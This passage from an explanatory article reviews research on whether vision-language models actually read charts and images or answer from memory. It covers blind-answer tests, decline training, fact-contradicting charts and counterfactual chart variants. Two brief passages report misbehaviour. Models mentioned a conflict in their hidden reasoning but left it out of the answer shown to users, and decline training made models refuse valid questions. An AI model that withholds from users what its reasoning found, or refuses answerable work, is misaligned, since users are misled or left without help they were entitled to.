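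|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.87 |

In the last three rows, the model gets no information from the text and guesses whenever the image is missing. The scores still vary widely because they also depend on how well the model reads images, so a model that reads images badly can look like one that ignores them. The scores also depend on the number of answer options. On yes-or-no questions such as those in VQA-RAD, a model with 70% accuracy with images would get a mirage-score of 0.71 by guessing without them. This may partly explain the high scores on medical benchmarks.

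Reporting both accuracies along with the chance level avoids most of these problems, since a reader can then work out either measure.

### How much the image adds

Studies differ greatly in how much models gain from seeing the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including 120 charts and other graphics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions about each image, basing three on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth on the image alone. Six open-weight models then answered the questions with and without the images.

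Without the images, the models got between 1% and 9% right on every type of question, including the original benchmark questions. Including the image raised accuracy by between 16 points (Phi-4 Multimodal) and 45 points (Qwen3.5-9B), averaged over the four new types. Accuracy without images is much lower here than in Asadi and colleagues' tests, partly because the new questions have no answer options to guess from. The two studies also tested different models. Singla and colleagues did not run the test without images on the proprietary models, partly because of its cost.

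Results for charts are published only with the image present, but the totals across all questions allow a rough check. On the questions rewritten from the originals, Llama-3.2 11B answered 38 of the 120 chart questions correctly with the image. Without images, it answered only about 8 of all 540 questions correctly. Even if all 8 were about charts, it answered at least about 30 chart questions correctly with the image that it did not answer correctly without it.

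*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared ten benchmarks using five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout. The average gain in accuracy ranged from 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents.

The lowest figure reflects the set-up as much as the benchmark. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, the images raised GPT-5.1's score on MedXpertQA-MM by 21.7 points. Ahmed and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, which cut off longer answers, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the blind questions. Ahmed and colleagues present these results as exploratory.

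InfographicVQA is the closest of their benchmarks to charts. The image added 54 points, but at least one of the five models answered 33% of the questions correctly without it. On DocVQA the figure was 8%. Almost all the questions in both sets are open-ended, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of the difference. Infographics often present public statistics, which a model may have seen in training, while the contents of a scanned letter or form are harder to know in advance.

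### Questions that need the image

Models answer some questions correctly without the image because the questions are flawed, and benchmark designers can fix those flaws. Selch and colleagues built their benchmark from 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had found in scientific papers, such as a figure that disagrees with the text. The model must choose which of four options describes the inconsistency. In early tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any part of the paper. Rewriting the wrong options did not lower this accuracy enough, so the team converted all four options from sentences into short records with fixed fields, which removed differences in length and phrasing. Accuracy without the paper fell to 34.0%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

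People could not use those hints to the same extent. Without the paper, eight researchers who answered ten questions each in the original wording got 27.5% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 70.1% right on the same questions. With the relevant excerpts, the researchers got 77.5% right and the model 81.6%, so comparing only those two scores would have missed the much larger gap without the paper.

The two measures gave different results for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the full set of questions, the new format cut its blind accuracy from 61.2% to 37.8% and its accuracy with the excerpts from about 78% to 65.9%. Its mirage-score fell from 0.78 to 0.57, but its visual reliance ratio rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. The excerpts include text as well as figures, so the ratio does not isolate reliance on the images.

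In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) went further by designing the answer options not to hint at the correct one. Each question includes a drawing of a molecule or reaction, an observed effect and four possible explanations of that effect. Each explanation points to a different feature that is present in the drawing. The question does not name the responsible feature, and the options are similar in tone and confidence. On a subset of 600 questions, removing the drawing made a large difference.

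| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 24.5% |

All three blind scores are below the 25% chance level. However, in the main tests Chen and colleagues ran each question three times and counted the majority answer. Under that rule, a model that guessed afresh each time would score only about 16%, while one that repeated its first guess would score 25%. If the team scored the blind runs the same way, the results lie between these two figures. Either way, the text gave these models little help, which shows that multiple-choice questions can be made to depend on the image.

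Filtering an existing benchmark takes less work. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with the image fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remainder. But the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. With five options and three models guessing independently, it would discard about 49% of the questions in even a sound benchmark. The remaining questions may also simply be harder. The team therefore recommends using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

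In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording of ReXVQA contains strong clues to the answers. It doesn't show that the other models used those clues, because Qwen2.5-3B had the advantage of training on questions from the same source.

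### Knowing the answer and reading it anyway

A correct answer given without the image shows only that the model did not need the image to answer. The model may still read the image when it has one, just as an economist who remembers that a country's debt rose can still see the rise on a chart.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image and 35 without it. At least 25 of those 60 are questions it got wrong without the image. For the rest, withholding the image cannot show whether the model read it, recalled the answer or did both. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with the image and 456 without it, so the image, or a luckier guess, made the difference on at least 185. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. A stronger test would change the chart so that it contradicts what the model remembers.

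In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in models' internal activity between mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses while the image was present. They ran Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct with and without images. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it needed it. They left out cases where the model answered without the image but gave a different answer or description.

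To keep the topic of a question from giving away its label, the team had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, then looked for pairs of wordings about the same image that led to different labels. Linear probes trained on these pairs predicted the label from the activity passing between the model's layers. Across the three benchmarks, their accuracy was 65% to 75% for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier given only the response text scored 45% to 67%. The probes beat it in every comparison, but sometimes narrowly, as with Ovis on MedXpertQA (68.0% against 66.7%).

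Probes trained on the difference between the model's activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. But the labels depend on whether the model declined to answer in the blind run, and the probes' input was computed partly from activity in that run, so they may only have detected the refusal.

The labels are only a proxy for whether a model ignored the image. Suppose a model says without the chart that the debt ratio rose. Given the chart, it reads 68 and 71 correctly and gives the same answer in similar words. Ben-Levi and colleagues' method would label that response mirage-like even though the model had read the chart. The probes therefore show that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether it would also answer without the image, but they don't show whether it ignored an image it was given.

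Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question's text gives little help. They present the idea as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether the answers changed.

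### Why training tolerates a missing image

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to how these models learn. In ordinary training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and the more probability it gave that answer, the smaller its penalty. Suppose 90% of the training questions about whether a line rose or fell have the answer "rose". A model that gives "rose" a probability of 90% every time, without using the charts, has an average penalty of 0.47 bits. A model that gives every correct answer a probability of 100% has a penalty of zero. The lowest average penalty possible without the charts would be 1 bit if rises and falls were equally common, and 0.08 bits if 99% of the lines rose.

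In general, the difference in penalty between the best model that ignores the image and the best model that uses it is

*H*(*A*|*Q*) − *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*) = *I*(*A*;*V*|*Q*)

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. *H* measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is the information the image adds once the question is known. When the question almost gives away the answer, *I* is close to zero and training has little reason to favour the model that looks. This shows that a model could do well in training while ignoring images, not that any particular model does.

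Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to respond to them. In an experiment that supports this point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 45% of questions shown with a blank or wrong image. After fine-tuning on ordinary examples with the right images, the rate rose to 96%.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy is to include blank and wrong images in training. They first train the connector between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. They then show the model each training question four times: with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

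They applied this method to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds. The mirage rate for blank and wrong images fell in all 15 runs, from 45–88% to 3–18%. A judge model labeled the mirages, and a comparison with human labels showed that it overestimated the rate, so the true figures are probably lower. The training had to include the wrong images themselves, since training on unanswerable questions about the right images left the rate at 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

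The type of wrong image made a large difference. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs:

| Image shown | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Charts were not one of the ten subject areas, but the same difficulty would probably arise with them. A model can easily distinguish a debt chart from a blank page or a photograph of a dog, but if an analyst uploads the chart for the wrong country, the model has to detect that the title or labels do not match the question.

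The training also made the models decline questions they should have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. Two runs of InternVL3-8B that differed only in their random seed show the trade-off. The first had a mirage rate of 13.5% and declined 6.2% of valid questions. The second had a mirage rate of only 2.9% but declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

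## Charts that contradict known facts

If a chart contradicts a fact the model knows, reading the chart and recalling the fact lead to different answers. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such charts to test 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

One example is a bubble chart of the planets in which each bubble's size shows the planet's diameter. In an ordinary version of this chart, Jupiter's bubble is much larger than Mars's, so a model asked which of the two has the larger diameter could answer "Jupiter" from the chart or from memory.

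Lee and colleagues swapped the two sizes to make a counterfactual chart, one redrawn with altered data so that the correct answer differs from the original or from real-world fact. An answer of "Mars" is now strong evidence that the model used the chart. "Jupiter" is still ambiguous, because the model may have misread the bubbles, or read them correctly and answered from prior knowledge. Distinguishing these two explanations requires further controls, which the study builds up to through three tests.

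### Real data and random data

The first test, VLAT, dates from 2016 and measures how well people read charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart, and its data mostly match reality. Eight of the 15 models beat the human average of 65.50%, but recalling facts may have helped them, and they may have seen the test in training.

The second test, reVLAT, keeps the chart types and the kinds of question but replaces the data with random values. GPT-5.5's score fell from 80.09% on VLAT to 66.19% on reVLAT. Recall may have raised its VLAT score. It may also have read the random charts correctly but still given the real-world answer, in which case the reVLAT score understates how well it reads charts. Random data may also be harder to read, for instance when a question asks about a trend.

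The drop is only a rough measure. With 53 questions and scores that vary this much from question to question, its standard error is about 6 points if the two sets of questions are independent. Some of the random charts, such as a scatter plot of arbitrary heights and weights, contradict no known facts, so they cannot show which source a model relies on.

### Asking for an explanation

In these runs, Lee and colleagues instructed the models to reply with only a letter. They also set each model's reasoning effort to its lowest level to make the results more repeatable, which for most of the proprietary models meant no reasoning. The models therefore had almost no chance to work through a chart before answering.

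A second prompt asked the model to describe where it looked, list the values it read, explain its calculation and then answer.

| Model | VLAT, letter only | reVLAT, letter only | VLAT, explained | reVLAT, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.73% | 93.29% | 98.79% | 93.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.43% | 79.62% | 83.40% | 73.24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.09% | 66.19% | 93.85% | 87.97% |
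| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.01% | 54.48% | 81.97% | 79.21% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.89% | 37.66% | 74.95% | 70.77% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost 22 points on the random charts, and the gap between its two scores shrank from 13.9 points to 5.9. Much of its difficulty with random data therefore came from having to answer immediately. Grok 4.20's scores nearly doubled, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 6 points on both tests.

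Grok 4.20 also shows why a small drop between the tests is poor evidence that a model relies on the chart. With letter-only answers, it lost 0.23 points when the data became random, the smallest drop of any model. Yet in the third test, it leaned more heavily towards known facts than any other model.

### A test built on contradictions

Lee and colleagues designed the third test, CVLAT, so that its charts always contradict the facts. Its 48 questions cover subjects such as economic indicators, politics and nature, where a model is likely to know the real answer. They left out questions about clusters and anomalies, which depend on patterns rather than facts.

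The choices always include the answer the chart shows, the true answer, and "Omit" for a model that is unsure. Some questions also have one or two distractors, which match neither the chart nor reality. Each model answered every question 120 times with the choices in varying order, for a total of 5,760 trials. All these trials used the letter-only prompt and the lowest reasoning effort.

Two controls test how well a model answers from the chart alone and from its own knowledge alone. In the first, the model sees the same altered chart with neutral placeholders instead of names. If Mars and Jupiter become "A" and "B", the model has no fact to recall, so its score measures how well it reads the chart. In the second, the model gets the question without the chart and is told to answer from its own knowledge. This resembles the blind test, except that the prompt does not imply an image exists.

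The first control can distinguish misreading a chart from overriding it, at least on average. Qwen3-VL-32B chose the answer shown in the chart in 73.06% of trials with anonymised charts, but only 38.12% with the real names. The plotted values were the same in both cases, so poor reading of bars and bubbles cannot explain the difference. The real names stopped the model from giving answers it could otherwise read from the chart.

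### The reliance index

Some answers match the chart or the facts by luck, so the scores first need a correction for guessing. For each question,

corrected score = max(0, *S* − *W*/*D*)

where *S* is the share of trials with the answer of interest, *W* is the share with a distractor and *D* is the number of options that count as distractors. On CVLAT, *D* is the number of options minus two, since the chart's answer and the known fact are both of interest. In the controls only one answer is of interest, so *D* is the number of options minus one.

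Lee and colleagues then divide each corrected score by the score from the matching control:

visualisation fidelity (VF) = score for the chart's answer / score on the anonymised chart

factual alignment (FA) = score for the known fact / score without the chart

The Visual-Factual Reliance Index, or VFRI, compares the two:

VFRI = (VF − FA) / (VF + FA)

It runs from −1 for a model that always answers from the known fact to +1 for one that always answers from the chart. The published formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero.

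Suppose the planet question has five options: Mars, Jupiter, Earth, Venus and "Omit". With the sizes of Mars and Jupiter swapped, a model answers Mars in 64% of trials, Jupiter in 24%, and Earth or Venus in 12%. *D* is 3, so the correction subtracts 4 points from each of the first two scores, leaving 60% for Mars and 20% for Jupiter. If the model scores 80% on both controls, VF is 0.75, FA is 0.25 and the index is +0.5. If it scores 60% on the anonymised chart instead, VF rises to 1, because the model follows the chart as often as it can read it, and the index rises to +0.6.

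The correction works less well on questions with three options. If the choices are only Mars, Jupiter and "Omit", a model that picks one of the planets at random gets a corrected score of 0.5 for each, since there is no distractor to subtract. In the controls, the other planet counts as a distractor, so the same guessing scores only 0.25. VF and FA are then both 2 and the index is zero, as if the model had relied equally on the two sources. Grok 4.3, which read only 33.70% of the anonymised charts correctly, had both VF and FA above 1. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its weak performance on the controls, and they advise reading the index together with the share of answers that match neither source.

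### What the models and people chose

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chart in 90.80% of trials and Grok 4.20 in 17.45%.

| Model | Correct on anonymised chart | Chart's answer | Known fact | Neither | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.25% | 90.80% | 6.11% | 3.09% | +0.892 | +0.77 to +0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.70% | 79.44% | 13.65% | 6.91% | +0.669 | +0.44 to +0.87 |
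| GPT-5.5 | 75.26% | 49.01% | 38.33% | 12.66% | +0.247 | −0.01 to +0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.97% | 49.18% | 43.40% | 7.41% | +0.120 | −0.15 to +0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.20% | 32.62% | 47.20% | 20.17% | +0.048 | −0.27 to +0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.06% | 38.12% | 50.68% | 11.20% | −0.496 | −0.72 to −0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.83% | 17.45% | 57.76% | 24.79% | −0.594 | −0.78 to −0.37 |

Nine of the 15 models have a positive index and six a negative one, but the direction is uncertain for six of the 15, including GPT-5.5, because their intervals include zero. Four models clearly lean towards the chart: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five clearly lean towards known facts: the two Grok models, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout.

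When a model's index is near zero, even its sign can depend on the averaging method. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher average FA (0.671) than VF (0.552), which would suggest a lean towards facts, yet its index is positive. This can happen because the index is calculated for each question and then averaged. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the known fact far more often than the chart's answer, but its index is slightly positive because the normalisation adjusts for its poor chart reading.

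When shown the charts, the 32B and 235B Qwen3-VL models clearly favoured the real-world facts, while the 8B model did not. Greater factual knowledge does not explain this difference, because without the charts all three models gave the real-world answer at almost the same rate, between 62.7% and 62.9%.

Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may come from reasoning that the other models could not do. Lee and colleagues could turn reasoning off for GPT-5.5 and for the Claude and Grok models, but Gemini's lowest reasoning setting was "low".

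The team also gave the 48 questions to 30 people in the United States without telling them that the data had been altered. All 30 leaned towards the chart, with indices from +0.12 to +0.94 and an average of +0.64. They chose the chart's answer 60.76% of the time and the known fact 13.26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the chart more often than people did, mainly because they made fewer other errors. The human indices are not strictly comparable with the models' because the participants did not take the two controls.

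### Telling a model to trust the chart

An analyst who wants the chart's values could say so in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried one prompt that told the models to treat the chart as true even where it contradicted their prior knowledge, and another that told them to rely on well-established facts where the chart contradicted those facts.

| Model | Index, no instruction | Told to trust the chart | Told to trust known facts |
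|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.892 | +0.920 | −0.839 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.669 | +0.910 | −0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.247 | +0.185 | −0.537 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.496 | +0.600 | +0.264 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.594 | −0.262 | −0.473 |

Telling models to trust the chart moved 12 of the 15 significantly toward it, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-VL-32B went from favouring known facts to favouring the chart, while both Grok models still favoured known facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no room to improve.

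GPT-5.5 had plenty of room to improve, but telling it to trust the chart did not change its results significantly. On one question about the quarterly revenues of technology companies, it chose the chart's answer in every trial when the company names were hidden and in 97% of trials when they were visible. When told to trust the chart, it chose that answer in only 29% of trials. One question is weak evidence about the prompt in general, but it shows that the instruction can backfire even on a chart the model reads perfectly.

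The instruction to trust known facts also unexpectedly made Qwen3-VL-32B follow the chart more. The model's median response grew from 7 tokens to 212, and it often began by describing the chart and listing its values instead of giving a letter. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing out the values made the model use them, though they note that other explanations are possible. The gains from the explanation prompt on the first two tests fit this idea. If it is right, asking a model to list the values before answering may be more useful than telling it what to trust. The study did not use the explanation prompt on CVLAT, however, so this remains untested.

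### Counting in altered images

The same preference for known facts appears with simpler images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered images of familiar subjects, for example by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count such features. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. On 66 unaltered images, the models identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly. Across the seven kinds of test image, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact.

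Accuracy varied widely across the seven tasks. One task consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50% and half of the images are unaltered. Without that task, the average falls to about 11%. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg.

Two results point to the familiar subject as a major cause of wrong counts, though a model could also miscount because it cannot count small details. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of answers matching the familiar fact fell to 35.12%. A linear probe they trained on the vision encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. As with the scatter plots that Tartaglini and colleagues studied, the encoder contained the information even though models answered wrongly.

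A misleading expectation can also come from the image itself, not just from training. In one task, the models saw a new grid in which the number of marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell. They counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. A model might make a similar mistake on a chart whose line rises every year but one.

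Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Models may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them, so the decline does not prove that longer reasoning does harm.

Newer models do better but still have the problem. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0% and GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% on a set of altered game boards from *Vision Language Models are Biased*. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of original and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the altered images, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the originals, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered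 images.

Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Warning the models that some images were altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points, and turning on reasoning in four of the models raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points.

Worked examples can help more. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 solved examples in the prompt, half of them using altered images where possible. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered images but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones, so the model could evidently detect much of what it had been overriding. But Vo and colleagues found that examples of altered animals did not help o4-mini, whose output sometimes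 expressed doubt that the examples were correct.

How often a model answers from expectation instead of the image depends partly on the image's clarity. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) blurred pictures of unexpected scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Across 11 open-weight models, answers were more likely to match the image when it was clearer and when the model's expectation was weaker. Together, these two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes. Sharpening an already clear image did not help, so a higher-resolution copy of a legible chart may not correct the model's answer.

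None of these images are charts, and counting legs differs from reading an axis. The closest case to a chart is a software diagram, where an arrow shows how two named components are related. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) reports that reversing the arrow reduced models' accuracy by about 50% on some relations, because they kept answering from what the names suggested. Proprietary models made fewer of these errors but still made some.

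### When the known fact is the better answer

One could defend Grok 4.20 on the grounds that Jupiter is larger than Mars, and that a model should not repeat chart errors it can correct. Lee and colleagues accept that neither following the chart nor following known facts is right in general. They recommend models that follow the chart for exploring data and looking for anomalies. They also suggest that models that follow known facts might resist misleading charts, although they did not test this.

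When a chart and a model's memory disagree, the source that is wrong less often deserves more trust. Suppose 1% of charts show the wrong item as larger, and the model's memory of whether Jupiter or Mars is larger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent and the two sources disagree, the chart is about ten times as likely to be wrong (0.01 × 0.999) as the memory is (0.99 × 0.001). But if the question is about a country's debt last year, the model's memory might have a 20% chance of being wrong because the figure is new or revised. The chart is then about 25 times as likely to be right as the memory is. People usually consult charts for figures like the debt, so overriding charts as a general rule would do more harm than good.

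The answer also depends on what the user is asking. "Which planet has the larger diameter?" could be a question about the planets or about the chart. Each of the 30 people in the study mostly took such questions to be about the chart, which is natural in a chart-reading test. An analyst who asks for the values in a chart also needs to know what it shows, even if she suspects an error, because she can't find the error otherwise.

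The most useful response would mention both the chart and the known facts, but CVLAT has no way to credit it. A model that noticed the swapped planets had to pick Mars, Jupiter or another option without comment. If it chose "Omit" because of the conflict, its answer was grouped with the errors.

### What to tell the user

For the planet chart, a useful assistant would say that the chart shows Mars as larger, that Jupiter is about 20 times as wide as Mars, and that the chart's values for the two may be swapped. The user would then know what the chart shows and have a reason to check its source. If the assistant said only "Jupiter", the user would not learn that the chart was wrong and might use other numbers from it. Answering only "Mars" would pass on the error.

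Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, studied whether models tell users about such conflicts when the source is a text document instead of a chart. They judged whether a model flags the false claim, corrects it, makes clear what comes from the document and what from its own knowledge, and lets the reader check. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using only facts that all five had shown they knew.

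In the multiple-choice tests, where the models also wrote a short justification, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, flagged it more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so their reasoning sometimes mentioned a problem that they left out of the justification to the user. Models that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but some still adopted the false claim.

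When the documents came with realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim most often. A refusal stops the error from spreading, but the user still needs to know what is wrong with the document.

Luo and colleagues found that the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. If the same holds for charts, a model would probably flag a chart that shows Mars as larger than Jupiter, but it might not flag a debt ratio plotted at 71 instead of 68. The user would be unlikely to notice that error either.

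## The same question after the data change

Charts that contradict known facts can test a model only on facts it has learned. A model is unlikely to have learned which of four curves in a physics paper falls fastest. But if that chart belongs to a public benchmark, the question and its answer may have been in the model's training data. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave published charts new data and asked the same questions again.

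They used 440 questions about 321 charts. Of the questions, 150 came from ChartQA, 148 from CharXiv (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which uses charts selected from scientific papers, and 142 from *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses charts from 184 websites. The 15 models include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

### From one chart to ten variants

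The data behind most of these charts are not available, so the first step is to recover them from the chart images. GPT-5.2 writes a data file with the values, labels and groups it extracts, and a Python program that draws the chart from that file. Software compares the drawing with the original, and GPT-5.2 revises its work up to five times. Human reviewers decide difficult cases, such as charts with unreadable values. Jiang and colleagues dropped 14 of the 335 charts they started with, mostly very dense plots and unusual designs such as energy-flow diagrams.

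GPT-5.2 then writes a program that generates new data in the same format. Running it with ten random seeds produces ten counterfactual charts, or variants. The changes are larger than small noise and can alter rankings, proportions or the path of a line. Another program computes the correct answer from the new data, so nobody has to label 4,400 charts by hand.

The chart type, layout and visual encoding stay the same. So does the question, apart from small edits where the new data would make it unanswerable. A variant of the debt chart might show the ratio falling from 68 to 62, and the program would compute a change of −6 points.

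### The unaltered redraw as a control

Changing a chart's data means redrawing the chart, and redrawing alone can change a model's answer, as the tests with eight renderings showed. Jiang and colleagues therefore also redraw each chart from the recovered data without changing any values. If a model fails on this version, changed data cannot be the reason.

On average, the nine proprietary models did at least as well on the redraws as on the originals:

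| Benchmark | Original | Redraw, same data | Variants, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |

The redraws may be easier to read because many originals are low-resolution. When the team halved the width and height of the ChartMuseum redraws, the average for five GPT models fell from 53.5% to 51.1%, close to their 51.4% on the originals. Human reviewers judged 138 of the 142 ChartMuseum questions about as difficult after redrawing, two easier and two harder.

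However, the redraw cannot control for memory, because its correct answer is the same as the original's. A model that remembers the answer will get both right.

### Scoring the variants

Variant accuracy is the share of all variants that a model answers correctly. Conditional variant accuracy counts only the charts whose original question the model got right:

conditional variant accuracy = correct answers on variants of those charts / all variants of those charts

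The model's answer to each of these variants is one of three types. A correct update is the right answer to the variant. A stale prediction repeats the model's original answer, which is now wrong. A noisy update is a different answer that is also wrong.

Suppose the debt chart covers 2019 to 2024 and the question is in which year the ratio was highest. The original peak is in 2021, and the model answers correctly. It then sees ten variants:

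| Variant | Correct answer | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 2021 | Correct update |
| 2 | 2021 | 2021 | Correct update |
| 3 | 2019 | 2019 | Correct update |
| 4 | 2020 | 2020 | Correct update |
| 5 | 2023 | 2023 | Correct update |
| 6 | 2024 | 2024 | Correct update |
| 7 | 2022 | 2021 | Stale prediction |
| 8 | 2024 | 2021 | Stale prediction |
| 9 | 2020 | 2019 | Noisy update |
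| 10 | 2021 | 2022 | Noisy update |

The model's conditional variant accuracy on this chart is 60%. If it had answered the original wrongly, none of the ten variants would count.

An answer can count as a correct update without changing. The peak is still in 2021 in variants 1, 2 and 10, so a model that always answered 2021 would score 30%. In variant 10, the model changes an answer that was still right. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake on a CharXiv chart. The correct answer stayed at 0.13 after the data changed, but all three switched from 0.13 to 0.30.

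### How often the models updated

The rates below are averages over the nine proprietary and six open-weight models, and cover only charts whose original question the model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Models | Correct update | Noisy update | Stale prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA | Open-weight | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
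| CharXiv | Open-weight | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Open-weight | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

Noisy updates, in which a model gives a new wrong answer, were more common everywhere than stale predictions, in which it repeats the old answer. When a proprietary model failed on a ChartMuseum variant, noisy updates were more than three times as common. Most failures therefore do not look like a model reciting a remembered answer.

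GPT-5.4 answered 100 of the 142 original ChartMuseum questions correctly, but it got all ten variants right for only 19 of them. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar gap in visual mathematics problems. GPT-4o averaged 63.7% accuracy across ten versions of each of 501 problems, but it solved all ten versions of only 34.7% of the problems.

### Why the CharXiv average hides the failures

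The proprietary models did slightly better on the CharXiv variants than on the originals, so someone who compared only the averages would see no problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a typical case, correctly answered 98 of the 148 originals (66.2%) and 69.7% of the variants.

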